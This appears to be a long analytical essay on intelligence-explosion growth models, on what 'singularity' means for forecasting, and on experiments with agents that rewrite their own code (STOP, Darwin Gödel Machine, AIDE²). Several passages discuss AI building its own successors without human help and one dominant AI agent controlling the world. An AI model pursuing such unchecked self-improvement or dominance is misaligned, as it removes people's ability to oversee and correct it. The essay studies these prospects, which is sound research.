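In the accelerating case of the last section, algorithmic efficiency reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. This is called a finite-time singularity, and no real laboratory could reach one. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, built one of the first growth models with this property and warned that when equations in science predict an infinity, they usually stop being valid before that point. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models expects a real infinity.

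A growth model can be useful even if it eventually fails. Exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until they start to run out of food. Similarly, if AI levelled off at a billion times its present efficiency, a curve that goes to infinity might still describe most of its improvement. But it matters which curves actually go to infinity, and how far AI could get before something stopped it.

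### Faster than exponential, but always finite

In the standard equation, dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>, A reaches infinity in a finite time whenever the growth exponent p is above 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that p need only be slightly above 1. If k is 1 and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity at time 2 when p is 1.5, and at time 100 when p is 1.01.

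Other equations behave differently. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. Under exponential growth, A doubles in equal periods of time. Under this equation it *squares* in equal periods, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. This is "double exponential" growth, and it never reaches infinity.

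An integral separates the two kinds of growth. If A grows at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the date at which A reaches infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A<sub>0</sub> to infinity

If the total time is finite (and f(A) is always positive), A reaches infinity in that time. For f(A) = A<sup>2</sup>, the total is 1/A<sub>0</sub>. For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, because the time needed to reach a level A is log(log A/log A<sub>0</sub>), which grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm restores the singularity.

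The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones call growth "Type I" if its rate rises without limit but is always finite, and "Type II" if output becomes infinite in finite time. In their models, automating the production of goods can lead to Type I growth, and automating research can lead to Type II if each idea makes later ones easier to find. They classify Solomonoff's model as Type II and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions as Type I.

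One reason Kurzweil gave for preferring double exponential growth, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), was that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But finite matter would also eventually stop a double exponential, so this is a weak reason to choose one curve over the other.

Kurzweil derived the curve in two ways. In the first, better computers produce knowledge that leads to better computers, while the resources spent on computing grow exponentially. But those resources are an outside input, so the acceleration isn't self-sustaining. The second relies on a network effect. If each member of a network of *n* people gains in proportion to log *n*, the whole network gains in proportion to *n* log *n*. Ord suggests that a population of AI researchers could work like this if each learned a little from all the others. But duplicated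 work or harder problems could easily slow growth back to below exponential.

### When improvement comes in steps

In equations like these, every tiny gain starts speeding up research immediately. In practice, a gain has to be built into a finished system first, so Ord treats improvement as a series of steps, each with its own generation time.

Growth in discrete steps makes infinity much harder to reach. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A<sup>2</sup> per year. In the continuous equation, it reaches infinity after one year. If the laboratory instead adds A<sup>2</sup> once a year, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over five years. A soon becomes enormous but stays finite, because only a finite number of yearly steps fit into any finite period.

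Ord proves that A reaches infinity on a finite date exactly when two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

If both conditions hold, infinitely many steps happen by a certain date, and A passes every finite level before that date. Without the first condition, only finitely many steps can happen before any given date, and without the second, A would stay below some fixed level even after infinitely many steps. Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradox about a runner who must complete infinitely many ever-shorter stretches.

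Larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes. To put numbers on them, suppose both start with A at 1 and a first generation of one year.

In the first process, generations last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. After four generations, or 25 months, A has 620 digits. A never reaches infinity, because that would take infinitely many generations, and their lengths have no finite total.

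In the second, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/*n* to A. These times do have a finite total, so A reaches infinity after about 100.6 years. One year before that, A is only about 460.

The first process would be far more dramatic to live through than the second. Ord is right that a singularity is harder to produce than the standard equation implies, but the absence of one is not reassuring, because we can infer almost nothing from it about how much growth could happen in ten years.

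Laboratories make many overlapping changes at once rather than working in neat generations. Ord also considers a continuous version of the model, in which today's rate of progress depends on how good AI was some time ago. If that delay is fixed, A still can't reach infinity, so the result doesn't depend on distinct generations.

### Doublings that take half as long each time

The "speed explosion" described earlier meets both of Ord's conditions, because its doubling times (2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on) add up to four years, and its gains have no limit. Ord and Chalmers both credit the argument to Solomonoff, but the version with a two-year doubling comes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky.

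Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory or a training run can't go any faster. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and each later one also takes 0.25 years. At year 4, speed is 32 times its starting level instead of infinite. At year 5 it is 512 times its starting level, and it keeps growing exponentially, 16-fold every year. The table shows how much the results depend on the minimum doubling time.

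| Shortest possible doubling | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Infinite | – | – |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 537 million times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | 65,536 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times | 512 times |

If the doubling time stayed at two years, the gain by year 10 would be 32-fold. Even if it could fall no lower than one year, the gain could be 16 times as large.

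Solomonoff's own, more detailed model starts when the computing power that a dollar buys is doubling every four years. A laboratory spends a fixed amount each year on machines that work as computer scientists, and the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of scientists, human and artificial. If each year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, the model reaches infinity after a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over 21, less than five times as long as with the full amount.

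Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" and predicted that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold over those 11 years. To convey the shock, he imagined a century of advances, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and large computers, arriving in a single year. But in the model, doubling the number of scientists always doubles the rate of improvement, however advanced computers already are. The history of chips contradicts this, because each doubling of performance has taken more research effort than the one before.

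Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, began with a model in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. He judged this too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge may take more computing. Under his weaker assumptions, growth is exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but there is still a singularity if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. The square could arise if knowledge both improved each computer and increased the number of computers.

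Speed therefore doesn't have to double with each generation to produce a singularity. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the *n*th generation of machines is *n*<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first. The generation times add up to about 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total is infinite. Ord reports that Moravec put the boundary just above *n* log *n*, which is the same kind of threshold as in the continuous equation. A minimum generation time removes the singularity in either case.

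### Infinities that come from the measure

Some quantities can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. One example is mean time between failures, which engineers often use to describe a machine's reliability. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and developers reduce this by two percentage points a year. The average number of tasks it attempts per failure starts at 10, rises to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 over the next four years, and reaches infinity in year five, when the system no longer fails.

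This series fits the standard equation exactly, with a growth exponent of 2. Reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%, but someone who saw only the time between failures might announce an intelligence explosion. Ord compares this with the first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, which had an infinity at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

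METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, has a similar problem. It estimates the length of the longest tasks that AI systems can do reliably, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in the test perfectly, at any length. It could still be bad at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas, and another system might do the same work with much less compute.

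Changing the scale causes less trouble if both measures can rise without limit. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so whether growth counts as super-exponential depends on which of them a researcher plots. But if A reaches infinity on a certain date, log A does too, so this change of scale doesn't remove a true singularity.

A broad measure can also stay finite when a narrow one doesn't, as in the narrow acceleration described earlier. Aghion and colleagues similarly point out that computing speed rose about 10<sup>11</sup>-fold after the Second World War, but power stations became only modestly more efficient and economic growth did not accelerate.

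### Ceilings, floors and phases

The size of a finite explosion would depend partly on where AI stops improving. Even a perfect reasoner would struggle to predict chaotic systems. Progress might stop long before AI reasons perfectly, at the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network or the limits of the available training data. The AI that starts the process might also have some weakness that it can't overcome. Ord concludes that different explosions could end at different levels, so we shouldn't assume that the final system would be close to perfect.

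Nobody has a good estimate of the ceiling on efficiency. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the results. He called the estimates especially speculative and agreed with a critic that the range should be much wider. A wider range would make very large intelligence explosions more likely.

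Lower limits on generation time are easier to reason about. Some loops, such as rewriting a scaffold, are very fast, but Ord doesn't expect them to get around the limit because each improves only a small part of the system.

If generation times reach a floor before AI reaches its ceiling, an explosion would pass through several phases. Ord describes them for the case in which each generation improves A by the same percentage:

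- At first, people do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI then takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
- Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
- Finally, A approaches its ceiling and levels off.

The example with a three-month floor gives a sense of scale. The second phase ends in less than four years. In the third, each three months brings a doubling that used to take two years, which is an intelligence explosion in the usual sense, with no singularity at all. If the ceiling were a thousand times the starting level, A could get there in a little over five years. A ceiling a thousand times higher again would add only two and a half years. (Both figures ignore the slowdown near the ceiling, so the real times would be somewhat longer.)

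This result depends heavily on the assumption that gains per generation stay the same. If ideas get harder to find and a larger AI workforce can't make up for it, each three-month generation will add a smaller percentage than the last, and the third phase will fall below exponential growth. Ord's theorem doesn't show whether that would happen.

### What a short record can't settle

Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The standard equation would suggest a singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow about 310-fold in a year and never reach infinity.

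More careful measurement doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true equation is dA/dt = 0.1 A log A, with time in years, and A has reached 1,000 and is doubling about once a year. A researcher measures how the speed of progress responds to A and finds an elasticity of 1.14, which is correct at that moment. Extrapolating from a power law with that exponent, the researcher predicts that A will become infinite in ten years. Ten years later, A is about 143 million. The researcher measures the elasticity again, extrapolates in the same way, and finds that infinity is still ten years away.

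The integral test adds up the time growth takes to pass through every level of A, to infinity, and the observed levels contribute only a finite amount. Two equations can agree exactly up to A = 1,000, after which one reaches infinity and the other levels off. Observed returns therefore can't confirm or rule out a singularity unless researchers assume an equation for the levels they haven't observed.

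An elasticity above 1 is still a reason to expect further acceleration for a while. In the example, however, the elasticity falls from 1.14 to 1.05 over the ten years, which should make the researcher doubt the power law. But real measurements of AI progress are much noisier than this and might not reveal so small a change.

Records of generation times would also be useful, and Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report them, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If progress were accelerating mainly because training cycles had fallen from six months to three, researchers would next need to find out how much shorter the cycles could get.

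## Singularity as a breakdown of predictive rules

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Few people who use the word about AI mean an infinite value in an equation. The article reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk both say we are already in the singularity, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts us in its "foothills". By Axios' definition the claim is fairly modest, since AI already speeds up AI research. A much bolder claim, and one closer to what Vinge meant, would be that our ways of forecasting have stopped working.

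### Four meanings of the word

People use "singularity" for at least four things, and each could happen without the other three.

| Meaning | Claim | A case where only this claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite value | A quantity in a model reaches infinity on a finite date | An AI system stops failing at a fixed set of tasks, so its average number of tasks per failure becomes infinite |
| Runaway process | Each generation of AI quickly builds a more intelligent one | Many rival laboratories improve their AI along a steep but finite curve that forecasters have identified correctly |
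| Single dominant agent | One decision-maker controls the world | Countries form a world government by treaty, without advanced AI |
| Loss of prediction | Rules that used to forecast events stop working | Gene editing makes some people far cleverer than anyone before them, but they can't improve themselves further and nobody takes control |

Chalmers uses "singularity" for a runaway process. Bostrom calls a single dominant agent a "singleton", which could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, or a democratic world government.

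In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people mix together three ideas about the singularity. The first is that technological change feeds on itself and accelerates. The second, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon" school and credits to Vinge, is that minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange. The third is that smarter minds will build still smarter ones. The moderate forms of these ideas support each other, but the strong forms conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip) to the year 2099 assumes that progress will stay on a smooth curve even after machines outthink people. That contradicts both the claim that nobody can predict such a future and the claim that progress would then run much faster.

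Because the two views conflict, if a familiar trend continued unchanged long after AI had overtaken human researchers, that would be evidence for smooth acceleration and against a loss of predictability.

Forecasters can avoid the contradiction by using trends only up to the point where they expect them to fail. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, does this in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He uses trends in AI's performance to estimate a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He says that what follows would be nearly impossible to forecast, but he still forecasts some of it, including companies that own many computers and employ few people, and delays wherever fast digital work depends on slow physical steps such as drug trials.

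### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a tribute to his friend, Ulam (1958) recalls discussing how technology kept accelerating and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

This is weak evidence of what von Neumann thought. It is one sentence, in Ulam's words, and it doesn't make clear which of the two men brought up the singularity. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said he wrote the first draft of the tribute in haste.

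In mathematics, though, "essential singularity" has an exact meaning that both men knew. Near such a point, a function doesn't settle towards any value, not even infinity. Within any distance of the point, however small, it comes as close as you like to every number. Taken literally, the phrase suits a failure of prediction better than growth to infinity. But Ulam may only have meant a dramatic break, and the sentence is about human affairs changing, not whether anyone could foresee the change.

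A forecasting method can evidently stop working even when no superhuman minds are involved. Ulam described von Neumann's forecasting, which drew on a detailed knowledge of history. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading to it were "amazingly correct". After the war, he thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately, but none came. Ulam suspected that game theory had encouraged too rational a view of events.

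Vinge first published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to Vinge's own list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The fullest statement came ten years later in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, whether through AI, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain. Such minds would drive progress much faster than people can. Vinge called this "a point where our old models must be discarded". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea and thought that von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary technological progress.

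Some of Vinge's evidence came from science fiction. Writers had once set galactic empires millions of years in the future, but when they extrapolated carefully they now met "an opaque wall" much sooner. This doesn't show much about forecasting, because novelists need characters whom readers can understand, a constraint that doesn't apply to a forecast of electricity use.

Vinge's distinction between "weakly" and "strongly" superhuman minds is more useful. A weakly superhuman mind thinks like a person but faster, while a strongly superhuman one thinks in ways that people can't. To argue that speed isn't enough, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

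People would struggle to keep up with a fast human-like mind, but they could understand its aims and methods. The standard growth model describes minds of this sort, since its AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. Even if that model is right and progress explodes, the results could still be understandable. Incomprehensible results would require strong superhumanity, which the model leaves out.

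### What the physics analogy supports

Thirteen writers and researchers published comments on Vinge's idea in 1998. Vinge replied that the singularity metaphor came from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. It meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is necessary, and didn't imply that anything becomes infinite.

General relativity fails at the centre of a black hole but still works at the event horizon. At the centre, it gives an infinite density, which most physicists take as a sign that they need a better theory there. The event horizon is the boundary from which light can't escape, so people outside can't see past it, but someone who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it.

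Vinge's claim that models "must be discarded" sounds like the centre, while his "opaque wall" sounds like the horizon. His underlying argument, that people can't foresee what minds much better than their own will do, supports only a horizon. Superhuman minds would still have reasons for what they did and could presumably model one another, so the limit would lie in the human observer.

Even the comparison to a black hole's horizon is too strong. Nothing gets out of a black hole, but people living alongside superhuman AI could watch what it did, ask it for explanations and revise their forecasts. The horizon at sea is a better comparison, because it hides what lies beyond it but moves with the ship. Some models might fail outright, such as a growth curve fitted to years when people did all the research. Those models would need to be replaced with better ones, which Vinge's 1998 explanation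 allows for.

Axios concludes that the people building AI increasingly believe we have already passed its event horizon. A traveller couldn't tell by looking around whether they had crossed a black hole's event horizon, but it is easier to test whether prediction has failed, because we can compare old forecasts with what happened.

### Can people predict a smarter mind?

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay gives the strong form of the argument, without endorsing it. In steps, it runs:

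1. To know what a mind will do, you must be at least as intelligent as it is. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play at its level.
2. After technology creates minds smarter than people, their decisions will shape the future.
3. So the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.

The chess example supports a much narrower conclusion. Someone who can't predict a single move by a strong chess program can still predict that it will win and that it won't give away its queen for nothing. A program rated 800 points above its opponent should take about 99% of the points. As the program improves, the result becomes easier to predict, even though a weaker player finds its moves harder to foresee.

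This reply depends on knowing the rules, the difference in strength and the program's goal. Outside chess, the goal is the hardest of these to know. If we know a superhuman AI is trying to make a company richer, we can expect the company to become richer, even if we don't know how. If we don't know the AI's goal, we can infer from its intelligence only that it will probably achieve that goal, whatever it is.

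The 1998 debate began when Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment. Bostrom's contribution focused on goals. He pointed out that calling the outcome unpredictable is a much stronger claim than saying we don't know it, because it means that nobody could know enough to predict it. Anyone who accepted this claim would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since no action would have foreseeable results. Vinge had urged people to try, by choosing good starting conditions, so he can't have believed the strongest version of the claim either.

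Bostrom also predicted that superintelligent machines would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that they would have their creators' values unless the creators made a serious mistake. He argued that only a few sets of values are likely to be influential when people build the first such machine, and that each would lead to a different end state. A forecaster could therefore list a small number of possible futures.

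The prediction about values is the weakest part because it assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend and that each generation will pass those goals on to the next. Small risks of failure add up over many generations. Bostrom also acknowledged that even if we knew what a superintelligence valued, we might not be able to work out which arrangement of the world would best satisfy those values.

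Hanson criticized Vinge's comparison between people facing superhuman minds and goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish can't understand us because they apparently can't think abstractly at all. Since people can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general, someone could explain a superhuman mind to them at least in outline. Groups of people also manage systems that are too complex for any one member. Hanson expected our view of the future to grow gradually less clear the further ahead we look, as it always has, and complained that many clever people had stopped thinking about it because it had been called "unknowable".

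Vinge admitted having no "killer argument" against this. Vinge still leaned towards unknowability, but had come to find a less extreme picture more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person's and draws on extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge was prepared to defend the claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. In *Singularity* (1998), a message to a public mailing list, Hanson found it hard to object to that claim. Nine days later, Hanson concluded in frustration that Vinge's concept amounted to little more than big changes arriving along with superhuman minds.

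Hanson argued successfully that such minds would not be completely unknowable. But understanding a result after it is explained is different from predicting it. Mathematicians could follow the proof OpenAI's model found for the unit distance problem, although perhaps most experts had believed the opposite result. A world full of such surprises might make sense in hindsight and still be very hard to plan for.

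### One mind or many

The chess reply works best when one player is much stronger than everyone else. If two equally strong programs play each other, a spectator can predict neither the moves nor the winner. How well we could predict the outcome of an intelligence explosion therefore depends partly on whether it would produce one dominant AI or many of similar strength.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, *Science*, 2026) argues that an intelligence explosion would involve many minds, and that the picture of a single enormous mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong.

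When DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason step by step, work on hard problems, their written reasoning contains something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Experiments by Evans and others that strengthened this conversational style showed that it contributes to the models' accuracy. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, and training that rewarded only correct answers was enough to make the behaviour more common.

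The other reason is historical. Evans and colleagues describe earlier leaps in intelligence as social: primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on what others had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions handle problems that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to involve billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results.

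This argument gives good reason not to imagine one indivisible thinker, but it counts only weakly against a single dominant agent. The debate inside DeepSeek-R1 takes place in one model, and a million copies with different jobs could still pursue one company's aims, as soldiers in an army follow one command. The argument also doesn't apply well to Vinge, whose 1993 essay included a network of computers and their users as one route to superhuman intelligence, and who expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to contain many parts.

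Ord points out that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If two laboratories follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. Theft, copying or a shared supply of chips could narrow the gap, so one laboratory wouldn't necessarily win.

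Physics gives some support to Evans and colleagues. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. Such a mind, if spread across the planet, could hardly operate as one tightly connected thinker, though its distant parts could still share a goal.

Some prediction would still be possible whether one agent dominated or many competed. A dominant agent's goals would be the main thing to know. With many competing agents, goals would matter less and scarcity more. Bostrom expected economic reasoning to explain some of their behaviour, just as economists can often predict which way a price will move without knowing the buyers.

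### Which rules would fail first

A predictive rule may fail when it depends on something that AI would change. Trend lines are the clearest case. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, a certain number of people and chips achieved that rate. Once AI does the research, a different process produces the progress, so the old rate is no longer a good reason to expect the same rate next year.

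Bostrom similarly argued in the 1990s, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, that Moore's law would lose its predictive power long before chips reached any physical limit. Doublings might well continue after that, but forecasters could no longer use the law to argue that they would. They would have to work out directly what is physically possible and accept more uncertainty about dates. This would tell them only what could happen if people wanted it.

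Institutional timetables would probably fail early too. A legislature that takes three years to pass a law assumes that the problem won't change much in that time. Over those three years, AI capability would grow eightfold if it doubled every year, and about 4,000-fold if it doubled every three months. Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, wrote in August 2026 that democracies, economies and legal systems weren't built to absorb AI at its current rate.

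However, slow institutions can make some other forecasts *more* reliable. The philosopher Max More argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would need money, physical equipment and the cooperation of slower organisations, so even a sudden leap in intelligence would change the world gradually. He expected a "surge" instead of a singularity. If this is right, forecasts of how quickly hospitals or builders adopt AI could stay accurate even after forecasts of what AI can do have failed. Vinge, by contrast, thought superhuman minds would depend on human organisations only briefly, because they would soon have their own infrastructure.

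| Rule | How well it should hold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Past rates of AI progress | Fails early | AI replaces the human research that set the rate |
| Institutional timetables | Fail early | They assume that little changes while people deliberate |
| Speed of adoption | Holds for longer | Buildings, money and human consent still cause delays |
| Patterns in jobs and wages | Hold until AI can replace most labour | They assume that employers need people |
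| Economics of competition | Holds if many agents compete | Scarcity affects agents of any intelligence |
| Limits of computation | Hold | They are mathematical theorems |
| Physical law | Holds | It applies to every machine |

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 debate, argued that we can learn what future technology won't do without knowing what it will look like. Relativity makes it very unlikely that anyone will send a message faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can make perfect copies of an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Vinge accepted that such examples show that some clear goals are unattainable, but warned that some supposed barriers might turn out to be misconceptions about what physical laws allow.

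Computer science has similar limits. One problem, Succinct Circuit Value, asks for the output of a huge circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that, in the worst case, the time an ordinary computer needs to solve it grows exponentially with the length of the description, so no amount of intelligence can produce a method that is always fast. But a superhuman AI might quickly solve most of the cases that people care about, and limits that computer scientists believe in but haven't proved are less secure.

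The most dependable rules are also the least informative about everyday life. Physical law excludes many futures, but we can't use it to predict who will have a job or whether elections will still matter. Nielsen wasn't sure that we could say much about social, political and economic institutions. Losing the ability to predict these things would hurt most, because people need to anticipate them to plan.

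### A wall or a thickening fog

Forecasts can lose their value without any sudden break. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that nobody can simulate the whole world exactly, so every forecast uses a simplified model whose errors build up until they overwhelm the prediction. Greater intelligence wouldn't remove this limit, so it applies to AI's forecasts as well as ours.

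Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 1%, the error doubles every year, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 100%. That takes about 6.6 years. Starting with a tenth of the error would add only 3.3 years. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, including the growth of the error, the forecast would become useless after about eight months. The prediction horizon would be much shorter, but forecasters could still predict the next month fairly well.

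Vinge expected a more abrupt change, with the new era beginning perhaps only a month or two, or even a day or two, after the first superhuman machine. Progress could jump if human work is the last bottleneck in AI research and a new model suddenly removes it.

But a threshold in the process needn't make our forecasts fail suddenly. In the standard growth model, the two cases worked through earlier, one on each side of the threshold for an explosion, were still fairly close after a year. A forecaster who had picked the wrong side would do reasonably well at first and then get steadily worse. Forecasts are therefore more likely to fail gradually, and at different times for different questions, than all at once.

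Vinge listed several symptoms of an approaching singularity: automation of higher and higher-level jobs, ideas that spread ever faster, research organisations that no longer run short of scientists, and large software systems that behave more like animals than like engineered machines. The last describes neural networks fairly well, since their developers train them instead of specifying every step. Because Vinge predicted these symptoms, their appearance can't show that prediction is failing, though it could show that powerful AI is coming.

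A better test would use a long record of forecasts made three months, one year and three years ahead, on questions of similar difficulty. If predictability faded gradually, the three-year forecasts would get worse first, then the one-year forecasts, and finally the three-month forecasts. A sudden break would make all three kinds of forecast fail at once for dates after the break.

Forecasters could fit new models to events after the break, and how well those models worked would matter as much. If they soon worked, the old rules would have failed but the world would still be predictable, as in Vinge's milder account of the metaphor. If every new model kept failing, even when predicting only a month ahead, something like the opaque wall would be real.

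The record should also separate forecasts that people make alone from those they make with AI, because the horizon beyond which prediction fails depends on who is predicting. If unaided forecasts got worse while assisted ones stayed accurate, people could still anticipate events, but only by trusting AI's predictions about what AI would do.

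## Experiments with AI systems that improve AI

If gains compound, an AI improved by one round of research should do better research in the next. Researchers can test this on a small scale by letting an agent change part of an AI system, measuring the result, and giving the improved version the same job. Few experiments include that last step. Most show only that an AI can improve a program or another model, while the AI doing the work stays the same.

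### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) started with a short program, the "improver", that asked GPT-4 for better versions of a piece of code, scored them and returned the best. It then ran the improver on the improver's own code. Only the improver could change, while GPT-4, the scoring rule and the test problems stayed fixed.

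The main problem was to detect a hidden pattern in strings of ten bits when some of the labels were wrong. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. One improved version also beat the original on five other problems. Its score rose from 21% to 75% on a set of logic puzzles, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

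When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the average score fell, and only three of 25 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies such as replacing random pieces of text, which did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver. A loop like this needs a model whose changes help more often than they do damage.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The system keeps an archive of every working version of the agent, and each round goes as follows:

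1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks, then more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

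The model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main run, did not change. After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a similar run raised the share from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes were sensible but unsurprising. For example, they began to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

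Keeping weaker agents helped the system improve. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues made the system always build on its highest-scoring agent, it reached only 39.7% on the benchmark.

Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the second gain seems too small to support that.

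### AIDE² and the agent that didn't change

Weco, a company that makes AI research agents, ran a similar loop on tasks closer to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE². Its inner agent tries to improve code for machine-learning tasks, optimisation puzzles and other agents' scaffolds within a fixed dollar budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps each new version only if it scores higher on data withheld from the inner agent.

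In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. In two more runs, the outer agent accepted two and four rewrites.

The final version pursues several approaches at once, whereas the original always built on its best solution so far. It also works from a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts.

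Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (a weather model) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

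The final agent beat the starting agent on every test. Its lead over the human-designed agent was clear on ALE-Bench but within the margin of error on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The weather result is the most interesting because nothing in the loop had involved weather or physics, but it comes from a single task with three runs per agent.

A better scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final scaffold and a larger budget, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original scaffold. On MLE-Bench, however, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance. If scaffolds help stronger models less, some of these gains will disappear with the next model.

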